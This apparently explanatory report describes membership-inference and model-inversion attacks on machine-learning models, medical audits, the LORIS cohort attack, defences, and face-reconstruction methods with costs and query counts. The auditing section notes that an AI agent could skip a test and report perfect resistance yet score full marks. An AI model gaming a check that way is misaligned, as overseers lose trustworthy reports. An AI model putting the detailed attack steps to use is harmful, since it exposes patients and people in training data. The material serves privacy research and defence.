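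Those results are averages on heavily overfitted models, so they don't show that an attacker can confidently identify any particular person's record as training data. According to *OSLO* (2024), high true-positive rates at low false-positive rates are hard to achieve with earlier label-only attacks. Testing systems that return face embeddings instead of labels or class scores requires a different method.

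The table gives what each attack requires in addition to the target's complete record.

| Attack | Other data | Queries to the target model per record tested | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The average training loss | 1 | None |
| Shokri and colleagues | Similar records, population statistics or made-up records | 1, plus any for making up records | 10 to 100 |
| Likelihood ratio | Enough similar records to train on | 1 to 18 | At least 64 for best results |
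| RMIA | The same, plus about 2,500 comparison records | 1, plus 1 for each comparison record, reusable across targets | 1 to 4 for a cheap attack, 254 for the strongest |
| Label-only | Similar records for setting the threshold | About 2,500 for images, 10,000 for patient records | At least 1 |

### Why a model that generalises well can still leak

A developer who closes the generalisation gap would defeat the simplest attack, the loss threshold, but may not end the leak. As with the fifty memorised patients, a few records can leak a great deal without moving the gap much. Carlini and colleagues found CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as another. More accurate models also tended to be more vulnerable.

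One explanation, Feldman's theory of memorisation, treats a population as a mixture of a few common types and many rare ones. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 training patients are the only examples of their type, and each of these types makes up about one patient in 10,000. The 500 types then account for about 5% of future patients, and a model that ignores the single examples will do badly on that 5%. Other one-off records are useless, such as a file with a miscoded diagnosis, but the training procedure can't tell them apart from the first case of a rare disorder. To predict best for new patients, the procedure may therefore have to fit both kinds of record, and the likelihood-ratio attack can detect that it has fitted them.

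Experiments support the idea that rarer records are more exposed. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and randomly mislabeled images were much easier still.

Yeom and colleagues had proved that a model can leak without overfitting, but their proof used a training program rigged to reveal which records it was trained on. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* that this can also happen with ordinary training. They first looked for records with unusual features. For each one, they trained reference models without it and checked whether the target model's score on that record was too high to fit the pattern of the reference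 models' scores.

On MNIST, the researchers picked out 16 images from 20,000 and could detect them in 74% of the models, with 93% of the "member" answers correct. The results for people were much weaker. For five patients in a cancer dataset, 89% of the "member" answers were correct, but the attack could give such an answer for only 3.2% of the models. For 13 people in a census dataset, 74% of the "member" answers were correct, and the attack could give one for 5.2% of the models. The study therefore shows that a well-generalised model can reveal that a person's record was used in training, but it doesn't show that this happens to many people.

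Long and colleagues attribute these leaks to a record's "unique influence". A record that strongly affects the model may still be safe if other records would have had the same effect. The unique influence can also appear in the model's answers about other people. For one person in the census data, querying the person's own record revealed nothing, but querying related records identified the person as a member of the training set in about 15% of the models, with no false positives. Blocking queries about known training records would not have prevented this.

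### Finding exposed records without retraining

A hospital that wants to know which of its patients are most exposed could run the likelihood-ratio attack on all of them, but it would have to train hundreds of models. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate the exposure from the one model the hospital already has. For linear regression, they calculate how much the loss on a record would rise on average if the record were absent from training:

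expected rise in loss ≈ 2 × leverage × error² / (n − p)

Here n is the number of training records and p is the number of features. Leverage measures how unusual a patient's features are, and the error is the difference between the patient's actual outcome and the one the true relationship predicts. A patient with ten times the usual leverage and three times the usual error would have 90 times the usual rise in loss. The rise is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training set. For a neural network, the researchers apply a similar calculation to only the last layer, which makes it 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as training 200 shadow models.

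They tested how well this score finds the 1% of records most exposed to the likelihood-ratio attack. On BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, the 5% of records with the highest scores included about 90% of the most exposed ones, compared with 74% for a ranking by loss alone and 5% for a random choice. On CIFAR-100, the score found 37% and ranking by loss found 24%. The score did badly on a language model in which only the last layer was trainable, where it found 8% to 9% and ranking by loss found 11%.

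The calculation needs the model's internals and the training data, so it is a tool for developers and auditors. It ranks patients by risk but doesn't measure how confidently an attacker could identify any of them. For that, the hospital would still have to train shadow models, but it could limit the full test to the highest-risk patients.

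## How exposed individual patients are to membership tests

A successful membership test shows only that a developer trained the model on someone's record. How much that reveals depends on who else is in the training data. If a hospital trained its readmission predictor on everyone it discharged, membership shows that a person was once an inpatient there. If a developer trained a model only on cancer patients, membership shows that the person has or had cancer.

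Ben Glocker, a computer scientist quoted by Ntumba in an article for Imperial College London, gives the example of a model that uses a routine blood test to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone doesn't show that the patient has cancer, but finding it in the training data does. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) points out that if everyone in the training data has a disease, membership reveals it even when the records have no field for it. If only half of them have it, as in a model trained on equal numbers of people with and without HIV, membership alone implies a 50% chance of infection. Membership can also reveal where someone received care, according to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), but the paper warns that detecting membership is not in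 itself a sign of a privacy risk.

### The 2026 audit of medical models

In 2026 Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and colleagues published an audit in *Nature* that measured each patient's risk from membership tests separately. According to TUM's *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), they attacked models built on seven established medical datasets, each with a different type of data, such as medical images, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) or electronic health records. The attacks failed for a large share of the data but linked some patients to a model with nearly 100% certainty. Researchers had previously considered common medical models largely safe from membership tests because the tests did little better than chance on average.

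Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, describe the measure of individual exposure that Knolle's team proposed. It is the probability that a model trained with the record gives it a higher score than a model trained without it:

exposure = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

The means and variances are those of the two bell curves in the likelihood-ratio attack, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. An exposure of 50% means the attacker does no better than chance. In the hospital example, the 34-year-old's exposure is 98% and the 78-year-old's is 52%. If the training data held 100 patients like the 34-year-old and 9,900 like the 78-year-old, the average would still be 52%, and a developer who checked only the average would think the model safe. The chance that an accusation is correct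 also depends on the prior.

Patients from groups with few members in the training data were at higher risk. Ntumba lists groups defined by disease, demographic characteristics and how the data were collected, and TUM adds certain anatomical characteristics in images. The likely reason is that few other records resembled theirs, as with the 34-year-old. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that minority patients tend to be over-represented among the most exposed. This doesn't mean that most minority patients are exposed. Daniel Rückert, a senior author of the audit, notes that some medical models also make less accurate predictions for minority patients. The same people may therefore benefit less from a model and bear more of its privacy risk.

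The number of patients at high risk also grew as the models became larger and more complex. Developers often use larger models to improve accuracy, so the researchers expect the problem to get worse without countermeasures.

Auditors can overstate these risks. They usually draw the training data for every shadow model from one fixed dataset, often taking a random half each time. The halves overlap, so the models differ less than if each had fresh patients, and the two bell curves are too narrow. Jälkö and colleagues show that with random halves the variance can be about half its true value, and that this inflated the average exposure in tests on pathology images and census records. If the 34-year-old's exposure (98.4% before rounding) came from such an audit, their simplest correction would lower it to about 94%. A measured exposure of 99.9% would fall to about 98.6%, so the most extreme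 cases would remain.

Comparisons between groups also depend on how the threshold is set. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) distinguishes audits that use one threshold for everyone from those that set one for each group or test each record separately. Jälkö and colleagues found that with a single threshold, false-positive rates can vary widely from patient to patient. A group may then seem more exposed partly because the test produces more false positives for its patients.

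### What the attacker must already have

Georg Kaissis, the audit's other senior author, told TUM that an attacker needs access to the model, the data point to be tested (perhaps from a cyberattack), and computers running models based on the same type of data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that membership tests are only a weak threat under realistic conditions. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each attack would work reliably and without heavy computation on a model that someone might deploy.

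| Requirement | Combinations or attacks that met it |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Test accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| At least 95% of "member" answers correct when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 combinations |
| Low or moderate computing cost | 5 of 13 attacks |

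No attack met all four requirements on any dataset. The reviewers conclude that defences that reduce a model's accuracy are hard to justify, especially in medicine, where even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences.

They also argue that a person can nearly always deny being a member. In Domingo-Ferrer's example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil is in the training data, and she finds that a record matching what she knows about him was used in training. Unless the data cover the whole population, that record could belong to someone else with the same details. If they do cover it, Alice already knew that Neil was included. Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox.

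The paradox relies on Alice knowing very little. An attacker who has Neil's own X-ray or electrocardiogram can search for that exact file, which nobody else is likely to share, instead of matching him by age and job. And if every patient in the data had cancer, confirming that Neil is a member reveals his cancer, even if the data include only 1% of the country's cancer patients. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership can itself violate privacy when the data come from a sensitive setting, such as addiction treatment.

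A thief who has a hospital's oncology files already knows who has cancer, so the audit's scenario also depends on a stolen record that belongs to an identifiable patient but doesn't reveal the diagnosis, as with the blood test. Even then, most attacks use the patient's true outcome, which in this example is whether the cancer treatment worked, and anyone who knows that already knows about the cancer. An attacker who doesn't know the outcome could try both, but would probably get more false alarms.

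Membership also tends to be least certain where it would reveal the most. A cancer clinic's files may include many patients from the training data, but those files already show that the patients have cancer. In a general laboratory's files, few patients will be in the training data, so a positive result is more likely to be a false alarm. For the 34-year-old, the probability of membership was 69% when one candidate in a hundred was a member. It rises to 96%, just above the reviewers' 95% threshold, if one candidate in ten is a member.

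Some attackers could act on 69%. Knolle's explicitly hypothetical example is a patient who had cancer years ago and now wants supplementary insurance. The insurer learns that a tumour model was trained on the patient's data and charges more. The patient may never find out why, in which case plausible deniability is little help.

The reviewers' limit on computation is also too strict for many clinical models. They count any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, but a logistic regression, a simple model common in medicine, can take seconds to train. Their argument about consistency is stronger, because different training runs can expose different people. A moderately exposed patient may therefore be safe in the one model that a hospital deploys, though a patient whose exposure is close to 100% would be at risk in almost any run.

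### Memorisation that affects later predictions

The audit assumed that the attacker has the exact record used in training. Training on that record may sometimes also affect a model's predictions for the same patient's later records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, studied this in four datasets (two of electrocardiograms, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency-department records). They divided each patient's data into earlier and later records, and for each dataset trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient's earlier records and about 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' predictions for that patient's later records, which none of the models had used in training.

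In every dataset, some predictions changed significantly, but none did when the researchers instead divided the models at random. The changes were mostly small, though a few exceeded 70 percentage points. In one electrocardiogram dataset, the effect was still detectable in some records made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

In the emergency-department data, the effect depended heavily on the type of model.

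| Model | Training records with a significant change | Later records with a significant change | Largest shift in a later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 points |

Knolle and colleagues had tuned all three models for accuracy on new patients, so careless training did not cause the memorisation. The figures suggest that an attacker with only a later record would usually fail, at least with this kind of data. The researchers did not run such an attack or check whether minority patients were affected more.

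The researchers' main concern is misdiagnosis, which can happen without an attacker. A model trained on a patient's normal electrocardiograms may underestimate the probability of a heart attack when that patient later has one. In simulated deployments, models trained on a patient's history were significantly more likely to miss some new conditions. They were also more accurate when the patient's health had not changed, so a trial that included both cases could hide the harm. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers had deliberately included many patients with new conditions, so the results do not show how often this would happen in a clinic.

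Such patients will be common, because hospitals often use models on the population that supplied the training data. Germany's breast cancer screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens. A clinic can't easily exclude past contributors, because developers remove names from training data to protect privacy. A list of contributors would solve that problem but would disclose membership. Differential privacy almost eliminated the effect on later records, but only when it covered all of a patient's records together.

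### An attack on a public cancer predictor

LORIS, a logistic regression publicly available on a US government website, predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to a type of immunotherapy. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could tell which of six public cohorts, each with 35 to 964 patients, its developers had used to train it. They trained 100 shadow models for every combination of cohorts and training settings, then trained a classifier to recognise each cohort from a model's answers or parameters.

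The website gives only rounded probabilities, but the researchers could still estimate LORIS's parameters from them. Using these estimates, the classifier gave the true training cohort of 964 patients a probability of 99.4%. It also gave 81.4% to a cohort the developers had used only for testing. Both cohorts came from the same original dataset, which probably explains the false positive. With the exact published parameters, the classifier gave the true cohort 100% and every other cohort less than 0.1%.

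The attack shows that a public web form can give an outsider nearly white-box access, but it reveals little about any one patient. Identifying a cohort is easier than identifying a person, and someone who knows that a patient belongs to one of these cohorts already knows about the patient's cancer. A complete LORIS record would also reveal the diagnosis, because cancer type is one of the model's six inputs.

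The researchers also tested whether an attacker could tell if a developer had added the smallest cohort, of 35 patients, to the 964. If the developer trained the logistic regression once, the attack was right 62% of the time using scores and 71% using parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. LORIS's developers had averaged many regressions trained on different parts of the data, a common way to get a stable model. With averaging, the figures rose to 92% and 100%, because averaging cancels out random differences between training runs and makes the effect of the data easier to see.

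LORIS is a real public model, but the researchers who attacked it were checking their answer against a published one. Neither the universities nor Jebreel and colleagues report an outsider using a membership test against actual patients. The OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies Knolle's audit as an incident in which harm has occurred. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, and the only attacks it mentions are the researchers' own. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a membership query can look like ordinary use and an attacker with a copy of the model leaves no log.

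### The tensor-train defence

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues propose replacing a model like LORIS with a tensor train, a function that calculates its output by multiplying a chain of small matrices. Each input determines the entries of one matrix:

output = G₁(x₁) × G₂(x₂) × … × G_N(x_N)

The developer first runs the original model on a sample of patients and rounds its answers to a few levels. With two levels, the rounded answer shows only whether the original answer was above or below 50%. The developer then fits the matrices to the rounded answers and scrambles them, for example by multiplying one matrix by a random matrix and the next by the inverse of that random matrix. This changes the stored numbers but not the output, so someone who steals the file learns nothing that they couldn't have learned by querying the model.

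The table shows how often an attacker correctly judged whether each of the six cohorts was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The last column gives the chance that the model ranks a patient who responded to treatment above one who did not, measured on the largest cohort after the model was trained on it. For differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger protection.

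| Model | Attack with labels | Attack with scores | Attack with parameters | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 82% | 91% | 93% | 74% |
| Logistic regression, averaged | 91% | 99% | 100% | 74% |
| Tensor train, two levels | 67% | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 72% | 78% | 64% | 73% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 57% | 58% | 52% | 58% |

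An attack on the scrambled matrices themselves was right only 51% of the time. The 75% figure is for an attacker who knows that the original model was a logistic regression and reconstructs its parameters from the tensor train's outputs.

The researchers describe the protection against queries as comparable to that of differential privacy. But for logistic regression, differential privacy with ε = 10 ranked patients better and leaked less to attackers who had the model's scores or parameters. The tensor train was better only against attackers who had its labels, though it did slightly better overall in similar tests on neural networks. Its practical advantage is that a developer can convert an existing model without retraining it, although the conversion in these experiments used data from 50 to 80 patients in the training set. Unlike differential privacy, it has no mathematical guarantee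 against attacks that use the model's answers.

### AI agents as auditors

Knolle's team wants developers to assess the risk to individual patients before they release a model, but few clinical teams have the expertise. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out a security audit that included a membership test. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, but no working code. The agent had up to 40 steps to program four tests and report the results. The models predicted either breast cancer or death in intensive care, with three versions of each.

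Three AI models audited each version three times, for 54 runs in total. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each got full marks in all 18 runs, at total costs of about $12 and $8 respectively. OpenAI's older GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18 runs and cost $27. Its failures included stopping before it had written a report, submitting an empty file and making an arithmetic error in the final score.

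These agents followed a specified procedure, which is easier than working out which patients are at risk. They had to use four shadow models and measure the attack's average accuracy on up to 200 members and as many non-members. In the reference solution, the attack was right at most about 52% of the time, which would look safe by the standard that Knolle's audit showed to be misleading. The marking was also too lenient to show whether an agent had run the membership test properly. Eniolade scored resistance to the attack from 0 to 1 and accepted any answer within 0.10 of the reference value, which was between 0.965 and 1 for all six models. An agent that skipped the test and reported perfect resistance would therefore have received full marks for that part on any of the six.

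## Reconstructing a person's face from a face classifier

A face classifier gives a photograph a score for each name, and model inversion uses these scores to reconstruct a face from a name. The attacker picks a name, starts with an arbitrary image, and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the name's score until it is high. The warfarin attack could try every possible genetic variant because there were only a few. Even a small black-and-white photograph has about 10,000 pixels, each with many possible shades, so an attacker can't try every face and needs to know which changes will raise the score.

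With white-box access, the attacker can use the gradient to calculate how to adjust the image. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the model's parameters, which stay fixed during inversion.

### The 2015 attack

Fredrikson and colleagues carried out the first attack of this kind on three small networks. They used a public collection of ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, and trained the networks on seven photographs per person. Softmax regression, the simplest, has no hidden layers and scores each name with a weighted sum of the pixels. The multilayer perceptron has one hidden layer, and the denoising autoencoder has two, which compress the image before the network classifies it.

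The attack starts with every pixel set to zero and takes up to 5,000 small steps to minimise a cost:

cost of an image = 1 − (the model's score for the target's name)

For the autoencoder, the attacker searches over the compressed version of the image, and removes noise and sharpens the picture after each step.

| Network | Error rate as a classifier | Average steps | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
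| Softmax regression | 7.5% | 6 | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 4.2% | 3,096 | 22 minutes |
| Denoising autoencoder | 3.3% | 4,729 | 12 minutes |

To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five real photographs, and either picked the matching person or said that the person was absent. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. For softmax regression, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and skilled workers close to 95%, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 75% for all answers, and up to 87% when the person was among the photographs. Skilled workers were those who had completed at least five tasks and got at least 75% correct, so the 95% partly reflects how the researchers chose them. The other two networks gave blurrier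 faces and lower scores, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

The same attack is possible with black-box access if the service returns precise scores. The attacker estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and observing the score, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. For softmax regression, this produced faces that looked identical to the white-box ones, but coarsely rounding the scores blocked the attack. For the other two networks, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days.

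### Why deep networks need a face generator

In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) tried the 2015 method on three deep networks that recognised 1,000 celebrities. The method's attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the targeted person, was 0% for all three. The images were meaningless patterns, yet the networks under attack identified them as the targeted people.

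A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 numbers, and very few combinations of them look like a face. A network trained only on faces can give almost any score to other images, so the search soon finds one that scores highly but resembles nobody. Softmax regression is less prone to this because its weights for each person already form a rough picture of how that person differs from the others.

Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the search to images that look like faces. They used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector (z), into an image. The discriminator D scores how real an image looks. The attacker trains both on public photographs, which need no labels and need not include anyone the target classifier knows. From then on, the attacker changes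 z instead of the pixels, looking for the value that minimises:

total loss = prior loss + 100 × identity loss

prior loss = −D(G(z))

identity loss = −log(the classifier's probability for the target's name, given G(z))

The prior loss penalises images that look unreal, and the identity loss penalises images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target. One run goes as follows, with invented probabilities:

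1. The attacker draws a random z, and the generator turns it into the face of a person who doesn't exist. The classifier gives the target's name a probability of 0.001, so the identity loss is 6.9.
2. The attacker calculates how each number in z affects the total loss, working back through the classifier, the discriminator and the generator, and changes z slightly to reduce it.
3. After 1,500 such steps, the face has changed in ways that the classifier associates with the target, for example in the shape of the jaw. The probability is now 0.99 and the identity loss 0.01.
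4. The attacker repeats the search from four other random starts and keeps the face with the lowest identity loss.

This attack, GMI, had an attack accuracy of 28% to 46% on the three networks. When the separate classifier could name five people instead of one, the target was among them 53% to 76% of the time. A control that generated realistic faces without using the target network scored 0%, so the information about identity came from that network.

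### What later white-box attacks changed

GMI's generator learns what faces look like in general, without reference to the people the classifier was trained to recognise. For their attack, KED-MI, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, first used the target classifier to label the public photographs. Their discriminator is trained to predict these labels as well as detect fakes, which pushes the generator towards features that the classifier uses to tell people apart. KED-MI also searches for a region of latent vectors instead of a single one. It adjusts the region's centre and width so that random points within it score well on average, which makes the search less likely to settle on one unusual image that happens to score well. On the strongest of the three networks, attack accuracy was 81%, compared with 31% for GMI in the same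 test. When the attacker combined three networks trained on the same people, accuracy was 95%.

In both attacks, the public faces came from the same collection as the private ones and had the same cropping and lighting, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. KED-MI's accuracy on another of the networks fell from 72% to 36% when the public faces came from a different collection. KED-MI also needs a new generator for each classifier.

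*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) uses StyleGAN2, a publicly available image generator, instead of training a new one. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr photographs showing the whole head and the background, whereas the classifiers were trained on tightly cropped celebrity faces. The attacker generates many random faces, usually 2,000, and picks the 200 that score highest for the target. During the search, the attacker randomly crops each face before passing it to the classifier, so a face must score well under many different crops. Finally, the attacker tests each result under 100 stronger random changes and keeps the 50 with the highest average score. This last step matters because a misleading image can score close to 1 unaltered and close to 0 after a slight crop.

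Struppek and colleagues also replaced the identity loss. With the logarithmic loss, the push on the target's raw score is 1 minus the probability, so it falls from 0.999 at the start of the invented run to 0.01 at the end. The face stops changing while it still has many features of the random starting face. They used a distance from hyperbolic geometry instead:

loss = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

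Here u is the list of the classifier's raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is a list with 0.9999 for the target and 0 for everyone else. Because v lies almost at the edge of the space, where distances grow very quickly, the gradient stays large even when the target's probability is high. In one test, this loss gave an attack accuracy of 94%, compared with 76% for the logarithmic loss.

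Struppek and colleagues dropped the prior loss because it pulls the result towards the public photographs. Restoring it lowered accuracy to 79%. In a comparison that used public faces from a different source, their attack reached 88% accuracy, compared with 13% for GMI and 6% for KED-MI. An earlier attack that used the same StyleGAN2 model reached 62%, but took 35 minutes to two hours to prepare for each person. Struppek and colleagues needed about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 200 candidate images.

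Later white-box attacks mostly improve one part of this procedure:

- PLG-MI trains a generator that takes the desired class as an input, to make fuller use of the target model's knowledge than KED-MI does, according to Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024), in *Breaking the Black-Box*.
- LOMMA, as Liu and colleagues describe it, maximises the model's score for the name directly instead of minimising a logarithmic loss.
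- IF-GMI also searches over the generator's intermediate layers, which allows it to produce a wider range of faces than the latent vector alone.
- PPDG-MI uses the first reconstructions to retrain the generator slightly, and so narrows the gap between the public and private faces, according to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025).

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses Plug & Play, IF-GMI and PPDG-MI as its test attacks and describes IF-GMI as the state of the art for high-resolution images.

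### Attacks without gradients

A customer of a cloud service can't calculate gradients, but a generator makes the black-box search much easier than it was in 2015. StyleGAN2's latent vector has only 512 numbers, compared with about 10,000 pixels. Liu and colleagues search over these numbers with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries a batch of variations and draws the next batch from around those with the highest confidence scores. With public faces from a different collection, this reached an attack accuracy of 78% on a network trained on CelebA, a celebrity collection. Plug & Play reached 88% with full access.

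Plug & Play searches a later stage of the generator, where 7,168 numbers determine the image. When Liu and colleagues ran their algorithm at that stage, accuracy fell to 0.03%. Without gradients to guide it, the search reached values that the generator never produces from a normal latent vector, and the images stopped looking like faces.

Other researchers have replaced the search method. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) trains a program to explore the latent space, using the classifier's confidence score as the reward. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) instead trains a network to turn a list of scores back into a face, so the attacker doesn't have to run a separate search for each person.

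Queries cost money, and a long series of similar faces may alert the provider. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by training a surrogate, a local imitation of the target model. The attacker sends the service 2,500 generated faces and uses the answers to adapt a face recognition network downloaded from the internet. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, which needs no queries to the service. The resulting face is a good starting point for a short black-box search on the real model, which takes about 1,000 queries per person.

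An attacker learns little about most of the people a large classifier recognises by sending it random faces. Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a network that recognises 8,631 people, and 66% of the names were never the top answer. Their attack, SMILE, therefore also learns from the names ranked second to tenth in each answer, and gives more weight to names that rarely appear. In one test on this network, it reached an attack accuracy of 69% or 74%, depending on the surrogate. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 63%, and Plug & Play with full access reached 98%.

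A service that returns only a name still reveals where the boundary between two people lies. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, assume that a face far from any boundary is more typical of the person, much as the label-only membership test assumes that training records lie further from the boundary. Their attack, BREP-MI, works like this:

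1. The attacker generates random faces until the service gives one of them the target's name.
2. The attacker picks 32 random points on a small sphere around that face's latent vector and asks the service to name the face at each point.
3. If some of the faces get another name, the attacker averages the directions in which they lie and moves the opposite way.
4. If all 32 faces get the target's name, the attacker makes the sphere 30% larger and continues.
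5. The attacker stops when 1,000 rounds pass without finding a place where the current sphere fits, and keeps the centre of the largest sphere that did.

On a CelebA network, the attack accuracy of the intermediate faces rose from 23% at the smallest radius to 80% at a radius of 12.6, then fell at larger ones. Kahla and colleagues suggest that the search eventually fits quirks of the network unrelated to the person. An attacker has no photograph of the target for comparison, so can't tell when to stop. The final faces still had an attack accuracy of 76%, compared with 82% for KED-MI and 32% for GMI, which both had full access to the network. Accuracy fell to 46% when the public faces came from a different collection.

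The table shows how many queries each attack needs and their total cost at $0.001 per query, the low end of commercial prices according to Li and colleagues. Mirror is an earlier attack that searches with a genetic algorithm.

| Attack | What the service returns | Queries for one person | Cost | Queries for 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Scores | 80,000 | $80 | 4 million |
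| Mirror | Scores | 120,000 | $120 | 1.1 million |
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 | $3.50 | 52,500 |
| BREP-MI | Name only | 10,000 to 16,000 | $10 to $16 | 500,000 to 800,000 |

The figures for BREP-MI come from tests on smaller images and on classifiers that recognize at most 1,000 people. Its first step could require many more random faces on a larger classifier. If the classifier doesn't return the target's name for any of 20,000 random faces, as happened for most names in Li and colleagues' test, the attack can't begin.

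### What the reconstructed face contains

The attacker looks for a face that the classifier strongly associates with a name, without using any training photographs in the calculations. That association comes from all the person's photographs together, so the result is a likeness of the class. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist and say that they aim to recover a person's characteristic features, not the original pictures. Their generator probably has no latent vector that would produce anything close to a training photograph.

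The generator supplies whatever the classifier doesn't determine. Plug & Play produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from classifiers whose training photographs were much smaller and showed little beyond the face, so the generator makes up the fine skin texture, the clothes and the background. It may also make up parts of the face, because a classifier needs to learn only enough to tell the people in its training data apart. If nobody else in the data has a jaw and hairline like a particular person's, the classifier may have learned little about that person's nose.

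Chen and colleagues attacked a network that recognises the handwritten digits 0 to 4, using a generator trained only on 5 to 9. When the target was 0, GMI tended to generate a 6, which the network classified as a 0 because it had not been trained on 6s. A face generator trained on too narrow a range of people could make the same kind of mistake. When Struppek and colleagues used a generator trained on faces in works of art, attack accuracy on one CelebA network fell from 83% to 37%.

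Some attackers already have part of the target's photograph. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by covering the centre of the photograph and having the attacker fill it in. A generator trained only on public faces got the identity right 34% of the time, and access to the strongest target network raised this to 82%. Only this 48-point increase measures what the network leaked. The initial 34% came from the visible part of the photograph and general knowledge of faces.

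An attacker may not know which features to trust. Struppek and colleagues show three faces that look quite different from the target and from one another, yet all score close to 1 for the target's name. Their final selection removes many such failures, but not all. Researchers disagree about how far attack accuracy reflects a real resemblance.

Inversion can work even when the model hasn't memorised any one photograph. Zhang and colleagues prove that the more a model relies on hidden features to predict a label, the more an ideal attacker can learn about those features from the label. In their experiments, training a network on more photographs per person made it a better classifier, and attacks on it generally worked better too. Preventing overfitting may therefore do little to prevent inversion.

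Zhang and colleagues also inverted a chest X-ray classifier, and a separate classifier assigned 71% of the reconstructed images to the right disease. Those images show what a disease typically looks like and needn't resemble any particular patient's X-ray, whereas a typical image from a face classifier depicts one person.

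## How much of the real face is recovered, and whether training-time defences prevent it

Almost all recent studies of inversion measure attack accuracy with a second classifier, which is trained on the same private photographs as the target network but has a different architecture. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) describes this classifier as an imitation of a human evaluator.

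### Do the reconstructions look like the person?

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced the second classifier with a multimodal model, which accepts both images and text. They gave Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. They had first tested this method with real photographs from FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. The answer was yes for 94% of the pairs showing the same person and 4% of the pairs showing different people.

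The table gives some of their 27 set-ups. The public faces are the ones that the attacker's generator learned from.

| Attack | Private faces | Public faces | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | FaceScrub | Flickr | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Flickr | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | Works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
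| PLG-MI | CelebA | Flickr | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% |
| KED-MI | CelebA | Flickr | 42.47% | 38.07% |

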